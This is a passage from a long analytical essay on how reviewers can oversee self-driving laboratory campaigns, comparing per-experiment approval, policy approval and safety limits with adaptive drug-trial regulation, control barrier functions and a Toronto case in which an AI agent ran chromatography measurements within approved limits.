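The sponsor must also give the smallest and largest possible size if the trial may grow, and name every dose that could remain if the trial may drop one. ICH asks for a comparison with other designs, including non-adaptive ones, and says that the number and complexity of adaptations should generally be limited.

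That last request limits the comparison with self-driving laboratories. A trial that starts with two doses and may drop one halfway has three possible continuations, and a regulator can consider each, whereas the ten-run reactor campaign can branch after every run. E20 is also mainly about confirmatory trials, which are meant to establish that a treatment works, while most self-driving campaigns are searches. A chemist can rerun promising conditions with fresh material, and false leads matter less if someone checks them before anyone relies on them.

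E20 appears to have still been a draft in early December 2026. ICH's members endorsed the text for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA's listing, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marks it "Not for implementation". ICH has finished other guidelines since. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* announces a final annex on good clinical practice, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports the adoption of another guideline in November 2026.

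### Who may see the results

A reviewer who approves each experiment knows the results so far, but ICH recommends that participants, investigators and the sponsor not know how the treatment groups compare until the trial ends. Doctors who hear halfway through that a drug looks weak may recruit fewer or different patients, and participants may drop out. ICH describes such effects as hard to predict and impossible to adjust for afterwards.

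ICH gives the job of applying the rule to an independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no other role in the trial and no conflict of interest. A separate group of statisticians prepares the committee's reports. The committee sends its recommended changes to designated people at the sponsor, who should normally be able to carry them out without seeing the data behind them. If the committee recommends stopping the trial early, the sponsor may see the key results before deciding. A sponsor that wants more access needs a compelling reason and should record who saw which data.

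Even the change in a trial's design can reveal its interim results. If the new sample size depends on the interim estimate of benefit, anyone who knows the rule and the new size can work out the estimate. ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sizes, so that many estimates lead to the same size. The sponsor can also put the exact rule in a confidential appendix, or tell hospitals only that recruitment will continue.

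This secrecy is mostly unnecessary for a robot and a plate reader, which measure the same way whatever the last result was. It matters more when a person grades crystals by eye or decides which odd-looking runs to repeat. It also matters more when a reviewer can see the yields while approving experiments. If the reviewer tends to question disappointing runs more than pleasing ones, the record will overstate how well the chemistry works.

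Drug regulators approve a policy but also have an independent monitoring committee review the results at each planned step, so their practice doesn't show a simple preference for policies. The committee has some freedom to depart from the policy's rule. In ICH's example, a trial plans to keep the more effective of two doses, but the interim data show that the doses are about equally effective and that the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from the rule in a case like this.

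One such method fixes the weight of each stage in advance. Suppose a trial plans two stages of 50 participants each, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the test results from the separate stages. The final test is

Z = 0.707 Z₁ + 0.707 Z₂

where the squares of the two weights add up to 1. If the treatment does nothing, Z₂ has the same distribution whatever size the committee chooses for the second stage, because Z₂ uses only new participants and its scale allows for their number. The false-positive rate therefore stays at 5 per cent even if the committee ignores the expected rule. The regulator has approved the weights and left the choice of size open.

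Using this freedom makes the trial less efficient. If the committee enlarges the second stage to 200 participants, the weights don't change, so each second-stage participant counts for less than each of the first 50. The trial then has 250 participants but only as much power as an ordinary trial with 225.

### What industry objected to

The European Medicines Agency published the responses to its consultation in its *Overview of comments received* (2026). The fullest early comments come from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, which complains that the draft repeatedly requires justification for adaptive designs. EFPIA argues that a trial with no interim analysis can be riskier, since it may run to the end before anyone learns that it should have stopped. It suggests that fixed designs should also require justification. It also sees little use in extra simulations and paperwork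 for well-understood designs, such as trials that differ from a fixed design only in having a few planned points at which they can stop early.

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the same complaint about the burden of justification, along with general praise for the guideline. The complaint seems fair, because a reviewer who asks how often an adaptive policy will mislead should ask the same about a fixed list of experiments.

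EFPIA's objection to the word "anticipated" matters more for the choice between approving a policy and approving each experiment. The draft repeatedly refers to the anticipated rule and gives the committee a part in deciding how to apply it. EFPIA says this leaves it unclear whether the sponsor has specified the design in full or only described a range of options. If the committee can routinely set the rule aside, the error rates and expected sizes that the regulator examined may describe a trial that never takes place. The fixed weights protect one of these figures, the false-positive rate, but EFPIA says such methods can be so conservative that they lose the efficiency that made the adaptive design attractive. EFPIA also asks whether sponsors may simply acknowledge in advance that an unexpected safety finding could override the rule, and adjust if one occurs. That is hard to reconcile with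 its objection to "anticipated", and a laboratory that writes a policy will face the same conflict.

### Keeping to a plan

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that choosing the best action at each moment can lead to a worse result than committing to a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and says it won't pay for flood defences. But once houses exist, the defences are worth building, and people who foresee this build there anyway. If the government could bind itself to its refusal, people wouldn't build there and it wouldn't have to pay for defences.

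A reactor cannot predict what a reviewer will decide, so the argument for commitment does not carry over directly to a laboratory. If a later reviewer has the same aims and beliefs as the policy's author, and both reason perfectly, each step of the best policy will still be the best choice when it is due. Commitment is useful in a laboratory only when one of those conditions fails or when other people try to predict what the reviewer will do.

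The first condition fails whenever a reviewer judges an experiment by its own result. Suppose the reactor's policy calls for run 7 to repeat run 1, at 50 °C and 0.5 mol/L. The repeat would use a tenth of the budget and is expected to yield 22 per cent, although run 5 has already reached 58 per cent. A reviewer who asks only whether the run could improve the yield will refuse it. But if the repeat yields 30 per cent, something in the laboratory has changed, and nobody can safely compare the early runs with the later ones. In the catalyst example, a repeat on the second day would have revealed the effect of the fresh solvent.

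Reviewers who understand all this may still refuse an experiment if they don't trust later reviewers to approve the rest. Suppose a laboratory needs four repeats to detect a drift. Each repeat costs 1, and the results are worth 10 if all four are done and nothing otherwise, so a policy that includes all four has a net benefit of 6. If a different reviewer decides on each repeat, and the first thinks each later reviewer is as likely to refuse as to approve, the chance that all three approve is one in eight. Approving the first repeat then has an expected benefit of 1.25 and an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 1.9. The first reviewer is right to refuse, and the laboratory loses the net benefit of 6 that the policy would have provided.

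If the reviewers could count on each other's reasoning, they would not have this problem. The fourth would certainly give up 1 to gain 10, so the third could safely approve, and so on back to the first. With an approved policy, they have that assurance without having to work it out on a night shift.

Commitment also matters when researchers can predict the reviewer's decisions. Suppose the fifth test of the two catalysts just misses its threshold and the team asks for one more batch. The request is reasonable on its own, since the batch is cheap and the result is promising. But a team that expects approval has no fixed number of tests. If it tests at the 5 per cent level each time, it has a 19 per cent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist within ten tests. The reviewer has to refuse the sixth batch because routinely approving such requests would raise the risk of false announcements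 in every campaign.

A later refusal is right when it responds to something the policy's author did not take into account, such as the solid on the cooling coil or the safety problem with the higher dose. One test is whether the author would have written the refusal into the policy if they had thought of the result. They plainly would have for the coil, but not for the dull control, because they knew the yield would be low and asked for the run anyway. The 2.1 °C rise in run 5 is harder to judge. If the author expected rises of about 2 °C and set the trigger at 5 °C to allow for them, the reviewer should probably let the policy continue. If the author chose 5 °C because it was a round number, the reviewer has learned something the author didn't know.

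ICH recommends making the rule for stopping a hopeless trial nonbinding, unlike the rule for declaring success. Statisticians set the boundary for success as if the first rule did not exist, so the false-positive rate stays within its limit whether the committee stops the trial or continues. A laboratory could similarly let a reviewer end a campaign at any time but require a formal amendment for any extra look at the data. The reviewer could then act on a danger, but could not inflate the false-positive rate by adding looks at will. Letting the reviewer remove individual runs is riskier, because removing only the controls would leave the campaign unable to detect drift.

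### What approval in advance does to the timetable

Early drug trials offer some evidence on whether one large approval saves time. *Analysis of integrated clinical trial protocols in early phases of medicinal product* (Fruhner, Hartmann and Sudhop, 2017) covers 2,969 early-phase trials that the German regulator BfArM authorised from applications made between 2004 and 2014. Of these, 671 used an integrated protocol, which puts several related studies into one application, whereas standard protocols would need an application for each study. A typical integrated protocol gives volunteers single doses of increasing size, then repeated doses.

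| Average per application | Integrated | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Days to first authorisation | 58 | 53 |
| Applications not accepted at first | 56% | 46% |
| Substantial amendments | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Days to approve all amendments | 22 | 14 |

The regulator found more deficiencies in integrated applications, and sponsors amended them more often. But each amendment took roughly 12 days to approve for both kinds of application.

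But an integrated protocol replaces at least two standard ones. Adding the averages gives about 80 days of regulatory time for one integrated application and 134 for two standard applications. Two standard protocols would also need a total of 2.4 amendments, compared with 1.9 for one integrated protocol. This rough calculation probably overstates the advantage of the integrated protocol, because a sponsor can prepare or submit the second standard application while the first trial is still running. Sponsors also chose which kind to use, so the trials may have differed in other ways. The applicants whom Fruhner and colleagues surveyed preferred integrated protocols because they saved time and money over early development as a whole, and the share of such protocols rose from 17.9 per cent in 2004 to 28.2 per cent in 2014.

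The averages also cover large differences between kinds of trial. Integrated trials that kept the dose stable took 43 days to authorise and needed 0.8 amendments, which is better than the average standard protocol. Integrated cancer trials that combined the first two phases took 78 days and needed 4.1 amendments. Approval in advance seems to have worked well when the later parts of a trial were easy to foresee, but when they weren't, the regulator still ended up reviewing the trial in stages.

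An integrated protocol isn't quite a policy in the sense used for the reactor, since it may contain several studies without an exact rule connecting them. Most laboratories also don't wait 53 days for permission. But a delay matters more when the work is fast, as it is with a robot. If each of the food-colouring robot's 48 rounds had to wait 12 hours for a reviewer, its four-hour campaign would take more than 24 days. Policy approval requires only one such wait, at the start, and it needn't grow with the number of runs.

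In a campaign as large as Snapp and Brown's, reviewing every experiment takes a lot of reading and can still let false positives through. Suppose a laboratory tests 25,000 variations of a material at the 5 per cent level, none of which differs from the original. About 1,250 will appear to differ by chance, and a reviewer could check all 25,000 proposals and results without finding an error in any of them. A policy of retesting every apparent difference with fresh material, at the same level, would reduce the false positives to about 60.

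## The case for approving limits

Every mixture the food-colouring robot can make from its three dyes and water is harmless, so a reviewer can approve them all at once without predicting which one the robot will make next or examining the software that chooses.

The same reasoning works for a dangerous reaction if the reviewer can find a range in which every experiment is acceptable. Suppose the chemist can set the temperature in steps of 5 °C and the concentration in steps of 0.1 mol/L, within the reactor's limits of 40 to 85 °C and 0.2 to 1.2 mol/L. That gives 110 possible experiments and about 2.6 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten runs. Nobody could foresee all those sequences, but a reviewer who accepts each of the 110 experiments has accepted every sequence. If more heat and higher concentration always mean more danger, the reviewer only needs to judge the experiment at 85 °C and 1.2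 mol/L.

This argument does not depend on the policy, which makes it attractive when the policy is a trained network or a language-model agent that no reviewer can read. At a meeting described in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, Jorg Taubel of Richmond Pharmacology, a British company that runs early drug trials, made a similar case by comparing an adaptive trial to a playing field. The trial has limits on such things as drug exposure and the number of participants, and researchers can respond freely to results within them.

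The argument depends on the word "every". Suppose two of the 110 experiments would cause a runaway. Ten experiments chosen at random would include at least one of them about 17 per cent of the time. But an optimiser chooses experiments by their predicted yield, so if those two are predicted to give high yields, it will choose them early.

Each experiment also has to remain acceptable whatever came before it. If every run leaves a little solid on the cooling coil, the tenth run at 85 °C is more dangerous than the first. Small risks add up too. If each permitted run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, ten runs have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one, but 25,000 runs would lead to 25 accidents on average. To keep the total risk over 25,000 runs at 1 per cent, the risk per run would have to be about 1 in 2.5 million. Capping the number of runs therefore limits the risk of an accident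 as well as spending.

### The Toronto campaign

The campaign that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026 shows how limits approval works on a real instrument. Chemists in Toronto wanted to know which oxidant best converts p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into an azo dye. They prepared the 28 wells of a plate by hand, using six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. An agent then chose which wells to measure with a liquid chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates a sample's components and measures the masses of their molecules.

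The agent drafted the limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher approved them. The limits fixed the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, a budget of 20 injections and the list of wells. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could act. After that, the agent could submit measurements within the limits without further approval.

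The agent could reach the instrument only through several layers of ordinary software, and every request had to pass them. The first layer compared the request with the approved limits and checked the switch and the emergency stop. The second confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project. A third, on the instrument's own computer, checked that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument and that the queue had room. A last check looked for runs that had failed to start.

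During the campaign the agent made 465 calls to its tools, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

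None of the 12 refused requests was an attempt to use a forbidden method, measure a forbidden well or exceed the budget. The campaign therefore shows that the software could keep requests in order and that this agent stayed within its limits, but not how well the limits would hold against an agent that tried to break them. Refusals were also more common among requests to the instrument than the total of 465 suggests, because that total includes analysis and file handling. Ten of the refusals came when the agent was submitting wells, and 31 injections it submitted went ahead.

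All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Under experiment approval, someone would have had to make 13 decisions in that time. The agent also did good work. It found that potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most dye, which a separate analysis of the same data confirmed, and it correctly flagged two wells where the sample transfer had failed.

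The limits were less secure than the checks. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval workflow. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and the researcher had the authority to approve more. But the software enforced whatever number was in the record, whether or not anyone had approved it.

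Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. It is meant to block new submissions and keep the agent from starting another turn until a person releases it, but it doesn't interrupt an injection already running. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a re-approval trigger.

Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The software controls which requests reach the instrument but doesn't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. This mattered little in Toronto, because the chemists had already stopped the reactions and each injection normally used a fifth of a microlitre. On the reactor, the same software would enforce a limit of 1.2 mol/L even if 1.0 mol/L was enough to cause a runaway reaction. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess the hazards before anyone approves the limits.

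### How the budget changed the search

Because the researcher asked for every well, the live campaign couldn't show how good the agent's choices are when it has to leave some out. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the same agent, built on the model Claude Opus 5, in 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. A simulated instrument returned the stored measurement for each well the agent picked.

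| Budget (injections) | Campaigns | Campaigns that found the best well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 to 24 | 13 | 13 |
| 28 | 1 | 1 |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it barely chose between wells and instead worked through them in sequence. It reached the best well, which is 20th in reading order, only at its 21st injection.

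The prompt told the agent to minimise injections, but it also asked for the best strength of every oxidant, so the agent had some reason to measure everything. The evidence for the change in behaviour comes from one campaign with the largest budget, on one plate and with one model, and Liu and colleagues say the result needs repeating. The change is still plausible, because an agent can plan around a known budget.

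If the effect is real, a reviewer who sets a budget also shapes the policy, much as a chemist does by setting λ in a Bayesian optimiser. The safety argument still holds, because all 28 wells were acceptable in any order. But a generous budget may slow the search, which a reviewer who thinks of it only as a ceiling won't expect. Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert set the budget deliberately and tell the agent whether to find the best condition quickly or cover the whole plate.

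### Limits on the state of the laboratory

The Toronto limits apply only to what the agent may request, so they don't control what happens after the instrument accepts a request. In the reactor, the mixture can get hotter than 85 °C even if the setting is limited to 85 °C, because the reaction adds heat.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework from researchers in China, places limits on the state of the laboratory. The state, x, includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of equipment and the stock of materials. The permitted region consists of the states for which

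cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i

where each cᵢ represents one limit. If the mixture itself must not exceed 90 °C, then c = T − 90, which is −10 at 80 °C, zero at the limit and positive beyond it. Other constraints can cover pressure, incompatible chemicals or the space in which a robot arm may move. VERID, a laboratory system described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), adopts this approach. It has limits on container volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and chemical combinations, and it checks them in a simulation before an experiment runs.

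Being inside the region now doesn't guarantee staying there. A mixture at 89 °C is within the limit, but if it is warming quickly, the cooling may not be able to hold it. *Safe-SDL* deals with this by using control barrier functions, a method that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace back to work on safe regions in the 1940s. Let h be the remaining margin, here 90 − T. In its simplest form, the method requires

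dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a mixture that starts below 90 °C never quite reaches it. Some earlier methods didn't let the margin shrink at all, which Ames and colleagues consider too restrictive.

With γ at 0.1 per minute, a mixture at 80 °C may warm by at most 1 °C per minute. The software subtracts the heating that comes from the reaction and works out what the heater and cooling coil may do. The reaction's own heating in this table is invented:

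| Mixture (°C) | Fastest permitted rise (°C/min) | Rise from the reaction alone (°C/min) | Permitted command (°C/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Heat by up to 0.6 |
| 85 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Cool by at least 0.1 |
| 88 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Cool by at least 0.6 |
| 90 | 0 | 1.0 | Cool by at least 1.0 |

If the agent requests 0.5 °C per minute of heating at 80 °C, the command goes through unchanged. If it requests 2 °C per minute, the software sends 0.6, the closest command that meets the condition. At 88 °C, the software replaces any request for heat with cooling. It overrides the agent only when a command would break the limit. The history has to record the corrected command, or the optimiser will attribute the results to a command that was never carried out.

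### What the guarantee requires

Ames and colleagues prove that a system starting inside the region stays there as long as every command meets the condition. They assume that the margin varies smoothly and that the controller's response has no sudden jumps. In a laboratory, the harder requirements concern what people know about the reaction and what the equipment can do.

The software needs an accurate figure for how fast the reaction heats itself. If the true figure at 80 °C is 1.4 °C per minute instead of 0.4, the software still permits another 0.6 of heating, and the mixture warms at 2 °C per minute, twice the permitted rate. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) explains that a controller can't apply the standard condition directly when the system's dynamics are unknown, because the condition depends on them. The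 paper proposes applying the condition to a known reference model and adding an allowance for the difference between the model and the real system. The chemist would still need some idea of how large that difference could be, and in the reactor campaign nobody knows where the danger begins.

The temperature reading also has to be right. If the probe reads 3 °C low, the software treats a mixture at 88 °C as if it were at 85 °C and may cool it by only 0.1 °C per minute. The mixture then warms by 0.7 °C per minute, although the limit is 0.2. Researchers have adapted barrier functions to cope with disturbances and imperfect models, but *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most of these versions assume the controller has the true state rather than an estimate. Some newer versions allow for measurement error if its size has a known bound.

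Finally, the equipment must be able to carry out the correction. A fouled coil that can cool by only 0.5 °C per minute can't provide the 0.6 °C per minute needed at 88 °C. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, in which no command satisfies both the safety condition and the equipment's limits. With the fouled coil, a safe limit would be about 82 °C, where the reaction's own heating matches the available cooling. A reviewer who approves a limit of 90 °C because the vessel can withstand it has overlooked the coil's cooling capacity.

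Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of the region, and show that the same method will then drive it back. That helps when a robot arm drifts a little too far, but it may not help with thermal runaway, which can overwhelm the cooling before any correction takes effect.

Because laboratory commands come one at a time, *Safe-SDL* adds a simulation before each operation. In one case, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst to a reaction at once. The simulation predicts a spike of 300 °C, so the software blocks the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A limit on the amount of catalyst would have allowed both versions. However, the simulation needs a good model of the reaction, and *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions for uncharacterised reactions. The framework's mathematics is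 also more developed than its laboratory evidence, since version 1.0 leaves empirical deployment results to later versions.

### Limits in early drug trials

Drug regulators have more experience with limits on both actions and outcomes. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers the first trials of a new drug in people, including integrated protocols that combine several stages. The agency revised it after the fatal trial in Rennes. It asks for limits that have fairly close equivalents in the reactor:

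| What the trial protocol should fix | Equivalent for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Maximum exposure in each part | Highest temperature the mixture may reach |
| Largest increase in dose or exposure between groups | Largest increase over the hottest run so far |
| Maximum number of groups | Maximum number of runs |
| Criteria for moving to the next part | Results required before using a higher concentration |

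Exposure is how much of the drug reaches the body, usually measured in the blood. It is an outcome of the dose, which is the action investigators choose. If a trial starts at 10 mg, has six groups, and can at most double the dose from one group to the next, the dose can't exceed 320 mg. But if the body clears the drug more slowly at high doses, doubling the dose may triple the exposure, and the trial could reach its exposure limit well before 320 mg. EMA also wants the highest exposure in any individual to be compared with the limit, since an average can hide one person whose exposure was far higher than the others'.

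The limit on increases is useful because it depends on earlier runs. If the largest allowed step had been 10 °C, the chemist could not have gone from 50 °C in run 2 to 80 °C in run 3. The chemist would first have had to do runs at 60 and 70 °C, which might have revealed a problem while it was small. Those runs would also have used two of the ten available.

The sponsor needs a substantial amendment to do anything outside the limits and criteria in the protocol, including going beyond the maximum exposure when it thinks the data justify doing so. EMA allows a protocol to let the sponsor take longer to review results before the next dose increase, but shortening the review always requires an amendment. In healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious adverse reaction or after severe reactions in two members of the same group. It can resume without an amendment only if the review's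 conclusion falls entirely within conditions set in advance.

Under the guideline, the regulator approves the limits, and reviewers then approve each step inside them. They have to review the data from one group before the next receives the drug, and the protocol has to name who decides. The guideline therefore doesn't support leaving a campaign alone once its limits are approved. The Toronto agent ran for 8 hours and 27 minutes without this second review, and it probably didn't need one because its samples were already prepared. A reactor run at a new temperature is closer to a new dose and more likely to need the review.

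German regulators have tried to reduce the number of amendments. Under BfArM's *Recommendations on complex clinical trials in mono-national clinical trials*, a trial can move from one part to the next without new approval if it stays within a "safety corridor" described in the protocol. Researchers may even add dose levels within the maximum dose and exposure. The corridor also includes thresholds for how often adverse events of every severity may occur, so a trial can leave it even if every dose was permitted. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* (Schultz-Heienbrok, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that authorities have accepted this approach in selected trials that include patients. It also warns that the regulator and the ethics committee may set different limits for the same trial.

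### What nobody thought to limit

A limit covers only the quantities someone has named. The Toronto budget applied only to the campaign, so it did not cover 12 other injections, 11 of which the agent had submitted one by one before the campaign was approved. These injections did no harm, but anyone who read the budget as a limit on all use of the instrument would have been wrong.

*Safe-SDL* lists accidents in automated laboratories, including overheated reactions, robot collisions and mistaken materials. It says they typically result from gaps in the stated limits, missing sensors or poor checks on the AI's proposals. In another case, a synthesis produced an unwanted compound with the same mass as the intended one. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system carried on and ended up with a complex mixture. A limit on impurities would not have helped, because the instrument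 reported the impurity as product. The remedy was a second kind of measurement.

Some rules can catch problems that nobody specified in advance. *Safe-SDL* proposes stopping an operation when sensor readings depart too far from the predicted course, whatever the reason. This would catch a fouled coil if the temperature rose unexpectedly, but it would have missed the unwanted compound, which looked exactly as expected. BfArM requires a new approval whenever the balance of benefit and risk changes significantly. That rule covers almost anything, but somebody has to notice the change and judge it significant.

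Sometimes people know which quantity matters but can't choose a number for it. *Three steps to writing adaptive study protocols* gives the example of deciding when to examine volunteers in a first trial, which depends on how the drug behaves in people. When the only alternative is an arbitrary boundary, it recommends writing down principles and a process for applying them. The reviewer then approves something closer to a policy than a set of limits.

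Limits also do little to make a campaign's conclusions reliable. The Toronto campaign ran each combination of oxidant and strength only once, in a single well. Three of the oxidant systems gave such similar results that their order was uncertain, given an estimated measurement error of about 13 per cent. The approved limits capped the agent's injections but did not set how many repeated reactions were needed to support a ranking. Even with a cap on the number of tests, someone has to decide the threshold for reporting a difference between two catalysts.

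### When the best result is at the edge

The best well in Toronto contained the highest strength of permanganate on the plate, four equivalents for each equivalent of p-toluidine. A still higher strength might have produced more dye, but it's impossible to tell from the results because production didn't rise steadily with strength. At the four strengths, from lowest to highest, it was 30, 78, 27 and 100 per cent of the best value. The agent couldn't test a higher strength because it could measure only the wells that the chemists had prepared.

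The reactor has the same problem. After run 5, the optimiser predicts a yield of 57 per cent at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L, with an uncertainty of 8 points. If that uncertainty is a standard deviation, there is about a 35 per cent chance of beating the 60 per cent predicted for milder conditions. A limit of 85 °C gives up that chance. It may also prevent an explosion, but a reviewer who signs before run 1 has no results for weighing the possible higher yield against that risk. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that fixed limits confine a laboratory to conditions already understood, which conflicts with the purpose of exploring. It proposes research into limits that widen safely as results come in.

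Until such methods are ready, a laboratory can start with tight limits and amend them, if amending them is easy. In Toronto there was no procedure for amending them, and the researcher bypassed the workflow within 20 minutes. Wider limits would mean fewer requests, but the case for approving them fails if they are wide enough to include an experiment the reviewer would have refused.

A laboratory can also require approval only for the experiments that need it. *PUDA* (2026) describes software in which an agent may choose from named commands and set their parameters but can't rewrite the code that controls the equipment. Riskier actions, such as heating a reactor or applying a voltage, can require a person's approval. Similarly, the reactor's software could run any experiment up to 85 °C and 1.2 mol/L without approval and send the proposal for 95 °C to the reviewer. The reviewer would then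 have five results to judge it by, including the 2.1 °C rise in run 5.

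## How much of a campaign's course can be foreseen

The proposal to run at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L followed from five results and a weight that someone set before the campaign. A reviewer who had imagined those five results could have calculated the proposal before run 1, but would have had no reason to choose them over the other possible results. To look ahead without having to guess the results, the reviewer can list the possible histories, run the policy many times on a simulated laboratory, or prove something that holds whatever happens.

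### Listing the decisions

Suppose each run has two possible results, a yield that rose and a yield that did not. The policy makes one decision before run 1. Two histories are possible before run 2, four before run 3, and 512 before run 10. With r possible results per run and T runs, the number of decision points is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1) = (r^T − 1) / (r − 1)

In a campaign of ten runs, there are 1,023 possible points at which the policy chooses the next run if each run has two possible results, and 349,525 if each has four. One campaign reaches ten of them. At a minute each, a reviewer could check the 1,023 in about 17 hours, but the 349,525 would take nearly three years of eight-hour working days.

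The written rule for the reactor does not have this problem because it depends on very little of the history. It raises the temperature until the yield stops rising, then does the same with the concentration. If the concentration starts at 0.5 mol/L and goes up in steps of 0.3 mol/L, and the temperature steps back only when the last increase didn't help, the rule can produce only 28 different sequences of experiments. A reviewer could list them on one page and would notice that four of them raise the concentration while the reactor is at 100 °C, one of them to 1.7 mol/L.

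A policy can use the whole history and still leave each choice open to checking. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, gives a rule for finding out why a change to a machine-learning model improved its score. Someone first lists the candidate explanations and the available tests. The rule then picks the test on which the explanations disagree most:

score of a test = Σ p(h) p(h′) (m_h − m_h′)²

The sum runs over every pair of explanations, p is an explanation's current probability, and m is the result it predicts. Suppose a chemist has two equally likely explanations for a stalled yield. If they predict yields of 60 and 40 per cent for a test, the test scores 0.25 × 20² = 100. If they predict 55 and 50, it scores about 6. A reviewer can check this by hand and see which pair of explanations led to the choice. Most of Guo's simulations had ten tests and a budget of four, which allows 5,040 orders. That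 is too many for a reviewer to read, but every order contains only tests that somebody has already listed.

There is no such list for a Bayesian optimiser, because its next experiment can depend on the exact value of every earlier yield. The reviewer therefore has to sample what it might do.

### Running the policy on a model

A program can simulate the reactor by calculating a yield and a temperature rise, with random error, from a temperature and a concentration. The policy chooses ten experiments on the simulated reactor, and the program records whether any of them ran away. The program then repeats the campaign with new random errors and new guesses at unknown quantities, such as the runaway threshold. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the policy, so it works for a trained network as well as a decision table.

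The true failure rate may be above zero even if no simulated campaign fails. If each campaign fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n campaigns is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no failures in 300 simulated campaigns, the reviewer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. With none in 3,000, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

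These rates describe the model, and they can change with its assumptions even when the policy and what is known about the reactor stay the same. Suppose a policy always ends up at 95 °C. If the program draws the runaway threshold uniformly between 90 and 130 °C, about one simulated campaign in eight runs away. If it draws the threshold between 100 and 140 °C, none does, however many times the reviewer repeats the simulation.

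A model can also leave out a mechanism, such as the solid that fouls the cooling coil. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has such a gap, and that the policy would then fail in one campaign out of five. That possibility alone contributes a failure rate of 1 per cent. Running 3 million simulated campaigns instead of 3,000 does not reduce this rate, so after a few thousand runs the reviewer would do better to question the model.

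### A policy that has only ever seen simulations

Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, introduced, trains a neural network to choose experiments entirely on simulated histories. The network never sees a real result until someone deploys it. Its aim is to learn about some unknown quantity θ, and the objective is the total information that the policy π can expect to gain over the campaign:

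I(π) = E[ log p(h | θ, π) − log p(h | π) ]

This is the information gain that Scientist AI estimates for a single experiment, applied here to the complete history h.

Each round of training starts with a value of θ drawn from the experimenter's prior beliefs. The network chooses the first experiment, the model supplies a result, and they continue until the last run. The training program then draws L other values of θ and scores the history by

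log [ p(h | true θ) / average of p(h | θ) over the true value and the L others ]

The training program adjusts the network so that such scores rise, then starts again with a new θ. The adjustment could be calculated exactly by summing over every possible history, but Foster and colleagues reject this except for small problems, because the computation grows as the number of possible results raised to the power of the number of runs. The program therefore samples histories, as a reviewer must for the same reason.

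In the main test, a policy has 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources that emit signals on a plane. The policy, a trained network, gained at least 10.9 nats of information (a unit based on natural logarithms), compared with about 8.8 for the best fixed list of measurements found and 8.3 for random ones. The extra two nats mean that the network narrowed the region of plausible locations seven or eight times more than the fixed list did. It made all 30 choices in about 0.05 seconds. A method that recalculated everything after each result took about two and a half hours and did no better than the fixed list.

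A policy like this can be quite easy to describe in outline. The network searched in a spiral until it found a strong signal, then took several measurements close together. The full policy for 30 measurements on a plane can't be drawn as a graph, but Foster and colleagues could draw one for a much smaller problem, with one source on a line and two measurements. The first measurement is always at about −0.4, and a curve gives the position of the second for every possible first result. Optimising the first measurement alone would put it at 0, so the policy makes the first measurement slightly less useful in order to make the second more useful.

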